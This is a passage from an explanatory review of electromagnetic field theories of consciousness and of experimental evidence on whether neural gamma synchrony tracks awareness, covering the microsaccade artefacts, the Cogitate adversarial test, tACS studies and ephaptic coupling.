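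One of his own examples also counts against the claim. He describes a magnet's field as computing the solution when iron filings settle into a pattern around the magnet, but he notes that a conventional computer could calculate the same pattern from Maxwell's equations. If a computer can do the same for the brain's field, it can reach any answer the field can, though perhaps more slowly and with more energy.

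McFadden's claim about experience could still be right if his claim about intelligence is wrong. The argument from physical integration is about how a system holds information, not which problems it can solve, so a computer might prove theorems without experiencing anything. But McFadden would lose a way of testing his theory. In 2002 he expected a robot without a conscious field to behave clearly differently from a person, and he wrote that consciousness in a digital AI would "clearly disprove" the theory. If a machine can act intelligently without being conscious, we can't use its intelligence to determine whether it is conscious. His evolutionary account would also be weaker, because a conscious field would have offered less of an advantage if neurons could have done the same work without one.

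## Other electromagnetic field theories and where they disagree

Long before McFadden, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler (1887–1967) proposed that what people perceive corresponds to electric fields in the cortex. Köhler had studied with the physicist Max Planck and helped to create Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive organised wholes.

### Köhler's currents in the cortex

When lights in a row flash one after another, people see a single moving light. Köhler thought that the brain process behind an experience must have the same structure as the experience, a principle he called isomorphism. On this view, when a person sees continuous motion, some continuous process should be travelling through the cortex.

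Electric fields seemed suitable to Köhler because a change in one part of a field affects the rest. Adding charge to one end of a metal object, for example, rearranges the charge over its whole surface. In his theory, a shape that stands out from its background makes one patch of the visual cortex electrically different from the tissue around it. Current flows through the patch and returns through its surroundings, and the pattern of flow corresponds to the shape the person sees. The correspondence preserves which parts are next to each other but not exact sizes and angles, so seeing a circle doesn't require a circular current.

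Köhler used these currents to explain an illusion. After people stare at a shape for a while, a new shape shown nearby looks farther from the first one's position than it really is. He suggested that the first shape's current raises the resistance of the tissue, so later currents take a different route. But neurons also respond less after prolonged stimulation, which could explain the illusion without currents. As Poom (2026) recounts in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, researchers largely abandoned field theories of the brain after insulating plates in animals' cortex had little effect on behaviour.

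Isomorphism is also a weaker claim than identity. A map shares some of a city's structure without being the city, so a field could match an experience's structure without being that experience.

### Pockett's spatial patterns

Susan Pockett, a neurophysiologist from New Zealand, argues that consciousness is "identical with certain spatiotemporal patterns in the electromagnetic field" (quoted in Jones and Hunt, 2023, *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*). Her evidence includes Walter Freeman's recordings from the surface of rabbits' brains. According to *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates*, the pattern of the waves across the surface depended on whether the rabbit was smelling something, but their frequency, amplitude and phase did not.

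The patterns also changed when Freeman trained rabbits to associate an odour with a reward, which suggests that the patterns reflected more than the chemical in the air. If the pattern is the experience of the smell, the odour should have smelled different to the rabbits after training, but they can't report whether it did.

In 2012 Pockett proposed that conscious fields differ from unconscious ones in their pattern of charge: negative at the surface of the cortex, positive below it, neutral in the next layer, then positive again. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues, in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, explain how she applies this to vision. Signals from the eyes first reach a middle layer of the visual cortex, and this stage is unconscious. Feedback that ends in the surface layer then produces a strong field with this pattern, and the person sees. Pockett accepts that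 her evidence supports the pattern only as a necessary condition for consciousness.

Unlike McFadden, Pockett thinks the field does not influence how neurons fire, so experience has no effect of its own on behaviour. People could still describe their experiences accurately, because the neurons that produce the field could also produce the words. But it is harder to explain why experiences suit behaviour so well. If pain has no effects, natural selection could not have favoured feeling pain from injuries over feeling pleasure.

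Barrett (2014) raises another difficulty in *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*. Suppose a surgeon cut every outgoing nerve connection from a slab of cortex that was producing an experience. Barrett says Pockett and other field theorists expect that the person could still report the experience, because the slab's field would reach the rest of the brain. This is especially awkward for Pockett, since neurons would have to respond to that field to produce the report.

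Jones and Hunt raise a different objection to Pockett's theory, in which the experience of a red spot is spread widely across the field. They ask what determines where the spot appears if the field's spatial pattern already determines its colour. The objection isn't decisive, because a single pattern can encode both, as an image file does, but Pockett has not said how the field's pattern would encode them.

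### John and the Fingelkurts brothers

E. Roy John, a neuroscientist at New York University, argued in 2001 that the brain represents things through departures from randomness. When a stimulus arrives, neurons in many areas fire less randomly and more synchronously. No single cell represents the whole percept, so something has to combine these scattered changes. John proposed that a field does this by resonating within a core of structures that includes the thalamus and parts of the frontal cortex.

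John's evidence included EEG recordings from 176 surgical patients, which changed in consistent ways when the patients lost consciousness and changed back when they regained it. But anaesthetics alter neuronal firing as well as fields, so the recordings can't show which matters. According to *Building Blocks for the Development of a Self-Consistent Electromagnetic Field Theory* (Keppler, 2021), John described consciousness as an "emergent property of sufficiently organized energy", but this leaves open how much organisation is sufficient.

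Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts, brothers who study EEG, give a more detailed account, which they call operational architectonics. When a group of neurons works together briefly, it produces a stable local field. The field appears in the EEG as a segment lasting roughly 100 to 900 milliseconds, and the brothers regard it as a simple experience. On their account, when fields in several areas begin and end at the same time, the person experiences their contents together. These combinations can join into larger ones, up to a whole scene.

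The brothers test whether two areas are linked by counting how often their segments change at the same time. If two electrodes each record 180 changes a minute, and changes within 10 milliseconds of each other count as simultaneous, each change at the first electrode has about a 6 per cent chance of matching one at the second. Chance alone would therefore produce about 11 matches a minute, so if researchers found 30, the areas would probably be linked. Unlike the synchrony in Crick and Koch's theory, this does not require the two areas to share a frequency or phase.

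Ward and Guevara (2022), in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*, object that the brain's intermediate processing also produces local fields, but people experience only the results. For example, nobody notices the steps by which their visual system works out a colour. This is a problem for any theory in which every stable local field is an experience.

### Theories in which all matter is conscious

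Tam Hunt, a philosopher and lawyer, and Jonathan Schooler, a psychologist, start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least some rudimentary experience. This spares them from explaining how experience arises from matter that has none, but they must still explain how many tiny experiences combine into one. Under their general resonance theory, nearby conscious entities combine when they vibrate at a shared frequency, because this lets them exchange energy and information faster. The smaller entities keep their own experiences within the larger one.

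The size of the larger entity depends on how far signals travel during one cycle of the slowest frequency its parts share. At 5 metres per second, a nerve signal covers 12.5 centimetres in one 40 Hz cycle, about the size of a brain. But Hunt's follow-up, *Resonance Cascades and Critical Avalanches* (2025), gives the speed of electromagnetic waves in grey matter as about 47 kilometres per second at 10 Hz. At that speed, a wave would cover 4.7 kilometres in one cycle, so signal speed can't explain why a field-based experience would be confined to one head.

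In the follow-up, Hunt also argues that fields do the brain's main computing, while neurons mostly supply the energy. He points out that bursts of activity cross the cortex at 0.10 to 0.15 metres per second, and estimates that signals relayed through synapses would reach 0.05 metres per second at most. But the observed speed is only a few times faster than his estimate for synapses, and more than 300,000 times slower than his figure for fields. He could reply that neurons take time to respond to a field, but that delay would also slow any computation that depends on their response.

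Hunt's calculation of how much information fields can hold also fails. He assumes a volume 200 millimetres across, divided into cubic millimetres, each with 100 distinguishable field strengths. He gives the result as about 10¹⁷ bits, a thousand times his figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain's synapses. The assumptions actually give

200³ × log₂ 100 ≈ 53 million bits,

which is about two million times less than his figure for synapses. His theory does make a clear prediction, though: the bursts should continue, with the same distribution of sizes, when drugs block synapses.

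Mostyn Jones, a philosopher who has written with Hunt, holds that everything consists of consciousness and that physics describes only how it behaves. He focuses mainly on qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as redness. He doubts that the brain encodes them in field patterns, and instead links each one to electrically active proteins. For colours, these are opsins, the light-sensitive proteins in the eye. In his theory, a visual image is laid out across the brain's maps of the visual field, starting at the retina. He also proposes that strong local fields along the circuits join the image's parts into one experience.

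Jones predicts that researchers will eventually find a protein for every quality, which gives them something specific to look for. The evidence so far is weak. Jones and Hunt cite monkeys that learned to distinguish more colours after gene therapy gave them a third kind of opsin. But nearly any theory of colour vision would predict this, because the extra opsin lets the eye distinguish more wavelengths. Colour in dreams is harder for Jones to explain. No light reaches the eye, so he would have to rely on opsins that he locates in the visual cortex.

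Jones also suggests that a protein's mass might determine its quality, through the energy given by E = mc². Jones and Hunt write that some of these proteins have similar masses but energies that are "exponentially far apart". That's a mistake, because the formula multiplies every mass by the same constant, so two masses that differ by 1 per cent have energies that also differ by 1 per cent.

Joachim Keppler proposes a related quantum theory, in which the brain produces conscious states by resonating with the zero-point field, the electromagnetic field in its lowest-energy state. This field exists everywhere, and Keppler holds that it already contains every quality of experience as a possibility.

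### A conscious field in the thalamus

Ward and Guevara reject panpsychism, partly because it conflicts sharply with everyday experience of objects such as rocks. They limit consciousness to living things. In mammals, they locate it in the electromagnetic field generated by part of the thalamus, probably the dorso-medial nucleus, which receives input from almost the whole cortex. In their account, the cortex computes what is present and the thalamus displays the result, so people experience the result but not the computation.

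They support this with the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman who never regained awareness after a reaction to drugs and alcohol stopped her heart and breathing. They report that an autopsy found her cortex largely intact but her thalamus badly damaged. But damage to the thalamus also deprives the cortex of input, so the case can't show which of the two contains the experience.

Ward and Guevara also use the thalamic field to explain why seeing differs from hearing. They doubt that neurons alone can account for the difference, because spikes are much the same everywhere in the brain. They propose that the thalamic field reproduces the structure of sensory information, which is different for light and sound. But they also argue from Maxwell's equations that the brain's charges and currents completely determine its field. Any structure in the field must therefore come from the activity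 that produces it, and a neuron-based theory could use the same structure to explain the difference.

Another problem is that fields spread, so those of the thalamus and cortex overlap. Ward and Guevara acknowledge that they have no quantitative argument for how a single thalamic field would dominate the local ones. Many thalamic cells also have dendrites that extend in all directions, so their contributions to the field largely cancel at a distance, unlike those of the cortex's pyramidal cells. This makes it harder to explain how a thalamic field could dominate.

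### What the theories disagree about

Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism’s Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, argue that every scientific theory of consciousness is already about electromagnetic fields. Electromagnetism holds atoms and molecules together and drives every spike, so any brain process a theory selects will be electromagnetic. If they're right, calling experience electromagnetic rules out very little, because the processes in a computer or a car are electromagnetic too. A field theory therefore has to specify which feature of the field matters for consciousness.

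| Theory | Feature that matters | Does the field act on neurons? | Could fields outside brains be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockett | Layered spatial pattern of charge | No | Yes, including artificial fields |
| John | Resonance within a core of brain structures | Little detail | Possibly, if organised enough |
| Fingelkurts brothers | Local fields that begin and end together | Yes, as part of how actions arise | Possibly, with a similar hierarchy of fields |
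| Hunt and Schooler | Shared resonance at many scales | Yes; in Hunt's 2025 version, fields lead | Yes, all matter has some experience |
| Jones | Strong local fields and the proteins involved | Yes | Yes, but a unified mind needs a strong, continuous field |
| Ward and Guevara | Information structure of the thalamic field | No detailed mechanism | No, only living things are conscious |

These theories can't all be right. If feedback in the visual cortex produced Pockett's pattern while the thalamus was inactive, her theory would allow an experience that Ward and Guevara's would exclude. Evidence that EEG rhythms vary with awareness doesn't show which theory is right, because a scalp recording mixes many sources. Poom uses such evidence to support another proposal, that slow, widespread rhythms provide the experience of space and fast, local ones fill it with content.

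The theories also differ in how much they depend on fields affecting firing. In *Sensing Qualia*, an outside sceptic suspects that the brain's fields are by-products of its activity and do not drive thought. If so, McFadden's theory is false, because it counts only fields that affect firing as conscious, but Pockett's could still be true. If fields do affect firing, Pockett could still identify experience with a field pattern but would have to accept that experience influences behaviour.

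Ward and Guevara say that the thalamic field is consciousness, but their restriction to living things creates a problem for this claim. Suppose a machine produced exactly the same field. If the field alone is the experience, the machine is conscious. If the machine isn't conscious because it isn't alive, then experience also depends on how the field arises, and they need to explain why.

### How specific the theories are

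In November 2025, Percy and colleagues published a review of 21 field theories. They found the theories by searching a research database and a catalogue of more than 300 theories of consciousness, and by asking three AI models. They scored each theory from 0 to 5 on how specifically it answers seven questions, such as what the minimum condition for experience is and where one experience ends. A score of 1 meant a general principle or analogy, 3 meant a specific mechanism with some measurable quantities, and 5 required an answer that experiments had validated.

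No theory scored 5 on any question, and Percy and colleagues found none that had been validated by a direct test. Sixteen theories scored at least 3 on one or more questions, but none did so on more than three. Pockett's theory received the only 4, for its account of how information becomes conscious. The theories of McFadden, the Fingelkurts brothers and Keppler each reached 3 on three questions. Jones's theory and Ward and Guevara's each did so on two, and John's theory and Hunt and Schooler's each did so on one.

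The scores measure how detailed each theory is, not how credible it is. One of the five most detailed theories relies on superconducting currents between regions of ordered water, although nobody has shown that superconductivity occurs in warm brain tissue.

Three of the review's four authors work at the Qualia Research Institute in California. They argue that field theories deserve more attention, and they favour explanations based on field topology, the way a field's regions connect and separate. They also thank McFadden, Keppler and both Fingelkurts brothers for help with part of the review. Their finding that no field theory has passed a direct test is more convincing because they have these reasons to be generous.

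## Does synchrony track experience or something that accompanies it?

Theories of synchrony, thalamic loops and brain fields all rely on the observation that when people become aware of something, neurons in different parts of their brains tend to synchronize their activity. Critics doubt that this happens as reliably as the early studies suggested. They also suspect that the synchrony is tied to something else that happens at about the same time as the experience, such as processing the stimulus or preparing to answer a question about it.

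### Eye movements that look like brain rhythms

Much of the human evidence came from a burst of gamma activity that scalp electrodes pick up 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. Researchers took it for a brain rhythm involved in recognition, attention and awareness. In *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades*, Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues (2008) recorded EEG and eye position together, examined single trials instead of averages, and found that the burst came at the start of a microsaccade, a tiny involuntary eye movement.

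When the eye muscles contract, they produce a sharp electrical pulse that contains many frequencies, including gamma. People make one or two tiny eye movements, called microsaccades, every second even when they stare at a fixed point. The rate drops after a picture appears, reaches a minimum at around 150 milliseconds and then climbs steeply, according to *Low-level and high-level modulations of fixational saccades and high frequency oscillatory brain activity*. The pulse might come at 210 milliseconds in one trial and 280 in the next, so averaging the gamma power over many trials turns the pulses into a smooth hump that looks like a brain response. If one kind of picture prompts more eye movements than another, it will seem to produce more gamma.

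Yuval-Greenberg and Deouell (2009) called the burst a "gamma-imposter" and urged researchers to reassess earlier findings. *Finding Gamma* (2008), a commentary on the discovery, asked whether EEG can measure gamma synchrony.

The problem affects some of the earlier studies more than others. Rodriguez's experiment with upright and inverted faces is vulnerable because it used scalp electrodes and its effect appeared around when microsaccades become frequent again. A pulse from the eye muscles also reaches many electrodes at once, which can look like synchrony between brain areas. Melloni and colleagues' result for seen and unseen words is less vulnerable because the effect came within 130 milliseconds of the word, while the rate of microsaccades is normally falling. Recordings from inside the brain, in patients or animals, are even less vulnerable.

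### Pictures that people see without a strong gamma rhythm

In *Stimulus Dependence of Gamma Oscillations in Human Visual Cortex*, Hermes, Miller and colleagues (2014) showed pictures to people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, over early visual areas. They separated gamma oscillations, which appear as a peak somewhere between 30 and 80 Hz, from a broad rise across many frequencies, which they attribute to neurons being active without a common timing. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* reports that striped patterns (gratings) reliably produced the oscillations, while faces, houses and noise patterns produced them at only some of the electrodes. Every kind of picture produced the broad rise. Since people have no trouble seeing a house, Hermes and colleagues concluded that gamma oscillations "are not necessary for seeing".

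Other researchers objected that gamma is common in natural vision. *Human visual cortical gamma reflects natural image structure* cites recordings from macaques that looked freely at 65 natural images, all of which increased gamma power in the primary visual cortex. Hermes (2015) replied that the original claim was about how strongly gamma depends on the image, and that for some images it doesn't rise above the recording noise.

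Later work supports the claim that gamma depends on the stimulus. Bartoli, Bosking and colleagues (2019), in *Functionally Distinct Gamma Range Activity Revealed by Stimulus Tuning in Human Visual Cortex*, found that the rhythm in people responds best to gratings and to reds and oranges, and that these preferences account for its response to natural images. Foster and Bartoli (2022), in *Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations*, describe an experiment in which small breaks in a grating greatly weakened the rhythm. If gamma were a measure of experience, people should experience a red grating more vividly than a photograph of a friend, or the experience should at least be special in some way, but Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, knows of no such finding.

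Crick and Koch's 1990 theory can partly accommodate these results. They thought that familiar combinations of features might not need synchrony, and faces and houses are very familiar. But people also see noise patterns, which are not familiar. A defender could also say that small groups of neurons were synchronous but out of phase with each other, so their signals cancelled at the electrode. That's possible, but it abandons the strong rhythms that made the theory attractive.

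### Whether binding needs synchrony

In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell reported that in macaques, the frequency of the gamma rhythm rises with the contrast of the stimulus. When contrast varied across a large pattern, groups of neurons only 0.4 millimetres apart had rhythms of different frequencies. Two such groups can't stay in phase. If one runs at 40 Hz and the other at 45, the faster one gains a full cycle every

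1 / (45 − 40) = 0.2 seconds.

A face half in shadow contains many contrasts, yet it doesn't look like several objects.

Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner tested binding more directly in 2003, using two gratings that moved across each other. Depending on how transparent the gratings look, people see either one moving surface or two surfaces sliding past each other. If synchrony binds features, neurons responding to the two gratings should be more synchronous when the gratings look like one surface. They were less synchronous in a motion area of monkey cortex. An earlier experiment in cats had found the opposite, so the result may depend on species or brain area, but a general mechanism for binding should not depend on either.

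Roelfsema worked on the 1997 experiment with squinting cats that gave synchrony some of its best support, but he now argues that oscillations and synchrony have nothing to do with binding. One of his main reasons is an experiment in which monkeys had to trace a curve mentally, without moving their gaze, to find which of two circles it led to, while ignoring a second curve. This requires grouping the pieces of one curve and keeping them apart from the other. Neurons in the primary visual cortex showed no gamma synchrony. They showed only a weak, slower correlation of about 0.01, spread over roughly 100 milliseconds, and in one of the monkeys even that was absent. Where the correlation was present, it was no stronger between neurons responding to the same curve than between neurons responding to different curves.

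Distance is another obstacle. Roelfsema reports that gamma synchrony fades to nothing within a few millimetres, whereas the head and legs of an animal in a picture may activate parts of the human visual cortex that are centimetres apart.

Roelfsema proposes instead that neurons responding to the features of one object all fire faster, and that this increase spreads along the object as attention does. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, which defends synchrony, points to a weakness in any such code. If two objects raise firing rates at once, the increase alone doesn't show which feature belongs to which object, but timing could. Roelfsema can accept this if the brain binds only one object at a time in this way. He cites a classic experiment in which people glimpsed a few coloured letters and sometimes gave one letter the colour of another, reporting a brown T after seeing a blue T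 and a brown R. We would expect such errors if binding takes time and attention.

Roelfsema's case is strong for the early visual cortex, where most of the recordings come from. It removes the original reason for expecting a link between synchrony and consciousness, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Separating gamma from awareness

In 2009 Lior Fisch and colleagues found that gamma activity in the higher visual cortex rose sharply when people recognised a briefly shown picture. But a stronger signal from the eyes also makes recognition more likely, so the gamma activity might reflect the signal rather than the recognition. Aru, Axmacher and colleagues separated the two by using two different methods to help people see (*Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect Conscious Perception*, 2012).

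Six epilepsy patients with electrodes on the visual cortex looked at pictures of people obscured by random noise, each shown for 150 milliseconds. Some pictures contained less noise, which gave the visual system better evidence. The patients had studied clear versions of others beforehand, which gave them prior knowledge. Better evidence and prior knowledge increased how often the patients reported seeing a person by similar amounts. If gamma reflects seeing, both should have increased it.

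Seven of the 62 electrodes responded specifically to pictures of people. At five of these, gamma was stronger when the patient reported seeing the person, as Fisch would have predicted. Reducing the noise increased gamma at six of the seven, but prior knowledge did not increase it at any. Aru and colleagues estimated that they had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent increase, so any effect they missed was probably fairly small.

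Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, reached a similar conclusion with MEG. Twenty-five people looked at faces that were sometimes barely visible. For those faces, gamma strength did not differ significantly between trials where people saw the face and trials where they didn't.

These results concern the strength of activity in one area. Aru and colleagues' clearest effects were also at 70 to 150 Hz, where activity is spread over many frequencies and mostly reflects how much neurons fire, so they are better evidence against local activity as the basis of consciousness than against a rhythm. Two of the authors, Singer and Melloni, had already argued that consciousness depends on synchrony over long distances, but the electrodes covered too little of the brain to test that. *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category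 tuning* (2012) gives their view some support. Visible and invisible faces produced similar face-specific activity in the visual cortex, but only visible faces changed synchronization and strengthened the connections between higher and lower visual areas.

A second set of experiments tested whether gamma accompanies seeing something or using it. In most studies of awareness, people report what they saw after every trial. They hold the stimulus in memory only if they saw it, and then make a decision about it. Pitts, Padwal and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, kept people aware of a shape while giving them no reason to use it.

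Thirty-two people watched a ring of red disks for a dim one. The ring surrounded a grid of 400 short lines, which briefly formed a square in 240 of 600 presentations. When questioned afterwards, half of the participants said they had not noticed any squares. The questions alerted them to the squares, and everyone saw them when repeating the task, although they were still irrelevant to it. In the last phase, participants looked for diamonds in the grid, which made the shapes relevant to the task.

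Squares produced more gamma activity (30 to 40 Hz) than random lines only in this last phase, about 400 milliseconds after the shape appeared. The people who had just become aware of the squares showed no such increase while the squares were irrelevant. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting one's perception*, describe the same pattern for drawings of faces. They also describe a slower EEG change, 200 to 300 milliseconds after the square appeared, that occurred whenever people saw the square, whether or not it was relevant.

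*The role of brain-localized gamma and alpha oscillations in inattentional deafness* found that gamma differed between sounds people noticed and sounds they missed. But listening for the sounds was part of the task, and task relevance is the condition in which Pitts and colleagues also found gamma.

Scalp electrodes can easily miss a weak rhythm in the cortex, and Pitts and colleagues measured the strength of gamma, not synchrony between areas. Their result still affects how to interpret the earlier studies. Melloni's participants had to remember each word and compare it with another, so their later brain activity may have reflected memory. The early synchrony is harder to explain this way. Repeating the experiment with words that participants don't need for their task would show whether the early synchrony is part of seeing the words.

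### Synchrony without consciousness

Synchrony often persists when a person loses consciousness altogether, although it should disappear if it is the basis of experience. Gray and Singer first recorded strong gamma rhythms in lightly anaesthetised cats. In 2005 Olga Imas and colleagues gave rats enough of three anaesthetic gases to make them unresponsive and found that flashes of light still produced gamma activity in the visual cortex, and that this activity was stronger than before. Koch, who had helped make the 40 Hz hypothesis famous, wrote in a 2016 review with Marcello Massimini, Melanie Boly and Giulio Tononi that gamma synchrony can persist or even increase under anaesthesia, in early non-REM sleep and in seizures.

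For seizures, they cited a 2009 study by Susan Pockett, the field theorist, and Mark Holmes. The study used electrode grids on the brains of people with epilepsy to compare waking with the unconscious period just after a convulsive seizure. Synchrony can survive in that unconscious period, which fits Pockett's own theory that the spatial pattern of the field matters rather than synchrony as such.

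Temporal lobe seizures allow a closer comparison, because people stay aware during some but not others. Marie Arthuis and colleagues recorded from electrodes deep in patients' brains and reported in 2009 that synchrony between distant areas, especially the thalamus and the parietal cortex, was higher in seizures that impaired consciousness than in those that didn't.

Defenders reply that the pattern of synchrony matters, not the amount. In a seizure, large parts of the brain repeat the same activity, while waking experience would need many synchronised groups of neurons to form and dissolve. McFadden gave a version of this reply for electromagnetic fields. The anaesthetic results are also compatible with it, since Imas and colleagues later found that isoflurane disrupted synchrony between the front and back of the rat's brain. But unless defenders specify the required pattern in advance,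 they can always say that an unconscious brain has the wrong one.

Ramón Guevara Erra and colleagues proposed a measure in 2016. They recorded from many sites, counted how many pairs of sites were in synchrony, and calculated in how many different ways that number of pairs could be chosen. If p out of N pairs are synchronous, the number of ways is

W = N! / (p! (N − p)!).

With ten pairs, W, the number of ways to choose which pairs are synchronous, is 1 if all of them are, 10 if nine are, and 252 if five are. It falls again as synchrony approaches zero, so too little synchrony counts against consciousness as much as too much. W was higher in waking people than in people who were asleep or having seizures.

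This improves on counting synchronous pairs, but W depends only on p, so it still measures the amount of synchrony, though it peaks when half the pairs are synchronous. A brain stuck in a single arrangement of five synchronous pairs out of ten would get the maximum W of 252. A measure of pattern would have to record which arrangements occur. Suppose two brains each keep five of ten pairs in synchrony for a minute, but one holds the same arrangement throughout while the other spends equal time in 32 different ones. The amount of synchrony is identical, but the variety is log₂ 1 = 0 bits in the first brain and log₂ 32 = 5 bits in the second.

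Defenders would need to make their reply testable by choosing the frequency band and the distance between sites in advance, and by stating how much variety consciousness requires. They should also predict that the arrangement changes when the experience changes. Anaesthetics that leave gamma strong would be a good test, because the amount of synchrony stays roughly the same while consciousness is lost. If the variety also stayed the same, the reply would fail.

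### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of a prediction about synchrony came from the Cogitate collaboration, in which supporters of two rival theories agreed on an experiment and on what would count as failure before anyone collected the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself. Its supporters predicted gamma synchrony between early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects, lasting as long as a person sees a picture. Supporters of global workspace theory instead predicted brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

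The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. All the pictures were easy to see. The researchers used brain scans with 120 people, MEG with 102, and electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients. They measured synchrony in a way that avoids a fault in the phase-locking value that Melloni used. Even if two areas are unrelated, a small number of random phase differences will not cancel exactly, so the phase-locking value (PLV) comes out above zero. Pairwise phase consistency (PPC) corrects for this. For N trials,

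PPC = (N × PLV² − 1) / (N − 1).

With 20 trials and random phases, PLV² averages 1/20, which corresponds to a PLV of about 0.22. The PPC averages zero.

The sustained gamma synchrony did not appear. Electrodes inside the brain showed synchrony between early visual areas and the specialised areas, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was at 2 to 25 Hz. Most of it came from the response to the picture's onset. If a picture sets off a similar wave in two areas at a fixed delay, their phases will match from trial to trial even if the areas don't interact. MEG gave much the same result. The predicted synchrony with the prefrontal cortex did not appear on this measure either. A brief gamma-band link did appear on a different measure, which tests whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together.

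The failure to find gamma synchrony is less conclusive than the number of participants suggests. Only 12 of the electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit no effect than an effect. In the electrode recordings, the Bayes factors for gamma synchrony ranged from 1.15 (almost no evidence) to 4.9 (moderate evidence). MEG covers the whole cortex and gave values above 3, but it estimates phase from outside the head, where noise can hide it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson is about the limits of such measurements, not the theories.

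Ferrante and colleagues state that synchrony theory does not make the prediction that failed. This is true of the versions that Crick and Koch or Melloni defended, in which a short episode of synchrony starts a conscious state and other processes maintain it. But the result counts against the view that the experience is identical to gamma synchrony between these areas. People kept seeing the face for up to a second and a half, and if the synchrony stopped while they were still seeing it, the experience cannot have been the synchrony.

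The experiment can't show whether synchrony distinguishes seen pictures from unseen ones, because it included no unseen pictures. It also compared synchrony for faces with synchrony for objects, so any synchrony that goes with seeing in general would have been the same for both and cancelled out.

Work in animals may fill some of these gaps, because researchers can record from single neurons in more parts of the brain. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes planned experiments to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, but does not report results.

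### Driving the two hemispheres in and out of step

All of these studies recorded synchrony without changing it. A few others have tried to change it in people viewing an illusion. Two dots flash at opposite corners of an invisible square, then two more flash at the other corners, and the sequence repeats. People sometimes see the dots jump sideways and sometimes up and down, although the sequence stays the same. Each half of what a person sees goes to the opposite side of the brain, so the brain has to combine information from both hemispheres to see sideways motion, but each hemisphere can handle vertical motion by itself, as *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* explains.

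Daniel Strüber and colleagues passed a weak 40 Hz current through electrodes over both sides of the head. People saw less sideways motion when the currents on the two sides were half a cycle apart, according to *Transcranial alternating current stimulation*. Currents in step had no effect, nor did 6 Hz currents.

Helfrich, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Selective Modulation of Interhemispheric Functional Connectivity by HD-tACS Shapes Perception*, repeated the experiment with 14 people and placed the electrodes more precisely. Without stimulation, gamma synchrony between the hemispheres was 9.5 per cent higher while people saw sideways motion, but gamma strength did not differ. Twenty minutes of stimulation in step increased the sideways motion people saw by 1.4 per cent, and stimulation out of step reduced it by 1.5 per cent. The difference between the two was statistically significant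 but amounts to less than two seconds in each minute of viewing. People whose synchrony changed more also tended to show larger changes in what they saw.

Both studies found the effect of out-of-step currents, but their brain recordings disagreed. After this stimulation, Strüber's team found more gamma synchrony between the hemispheres, whereas Helfrich's team found less. Two signals that are always half a cycle apart still have a fixed phase relation, so Strüber's team interpreted their result as the hemispheres being locked together at the wrong time. Helfrich and colleagues suggest that small differences in electrode position and current strength could reverse the effect. The current also swamped their recordings around 40 Hz during stimulation, so they had to discard those frequencies and could not observe the rhythm while they were driving it.

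The effect has not carried over to a related task. Bland, Mattingley and Sale (2018), in *No Evidence for Phase-Specific Effects of 40 Hz HD–tACS on Multiple Object Tracking*, asked people to track objects moving between the left and right halves of a display, which also requires the hemispheres to share information. Whether the currents were in step made no difference.

The experiments with ambiguous dots are the best evidence that gamma synchrony affects human perception and isn't just a sign that perception has happened. But they don't support the idea that more synchrony means more experience. People who see vertical motion have less synchrony between their hemispheres than people who see sideways motion, yet they are just as conscious. The stimulation seems to slightly influence whether information from the two sides gets combined.

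### What would distinguish a basis from a by-product

A decisive experiment would change when neurons fire relative to each other without changing how often they fire. Currents through the scalp are too imprecise for this. In animals, researchers can make neurons sensitive to light and then use light to control their firing much more precisely. But they would also need a sign of what the animal perceives, such as the eye movements of the squinting cats. If they scrambled the timing across many visual areas and the animal's perception stayed the same, synchrony in those areas would be a by-product.

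If perception disappeared instead, synchrony would be important, but it might not be the experience itself. Synchronous spikes have more effect, so scrambling their timing would weaken the signal, and perception might fail only because the signal was not passed on.

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could scramble the timing while making the receiving cells more excitable, so that those cells fired exactly as they would have otherwise. The experience would continue if synchrony only helped the signal get through, but would stop if the synchrony were the experience. In either case, the cells that control speech would receive their normal input, so the person would say that nothing had changed.

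## Do the brain's electric fields influence its neurons?

When many neurons fire in synchrony, they might affect other cells through the electric field they produce as well as through synapses. Physiologists call the field's influence ephaptic coupling. McFadden's theory depends on it, because he counts only fields that affect neurons as conscious.

The term "ephaptic" goes back to Angélique Arvanitaki, who found in 1942 that activity in one giant nerve fibre could excite another lying against it (Hunt and MacIver, 2026, *A historical review of ephaptic field research*). However, *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons* points out that this took an unnaturally powerful stimulus. The experiment doesn't settle whether the brain's own fields are strong enough to affect its neurons.

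### How a field changes a neuron's voltage

A neuron responds to the voltage difference across its membrane. When an electric field runs along the cell, the fluid outside one end has a higher voltage than the fluid outside the other. Current flows easily inside the cell, which evens out the voltage there, so one end moves closer to its firing threshold and the other moves further away.

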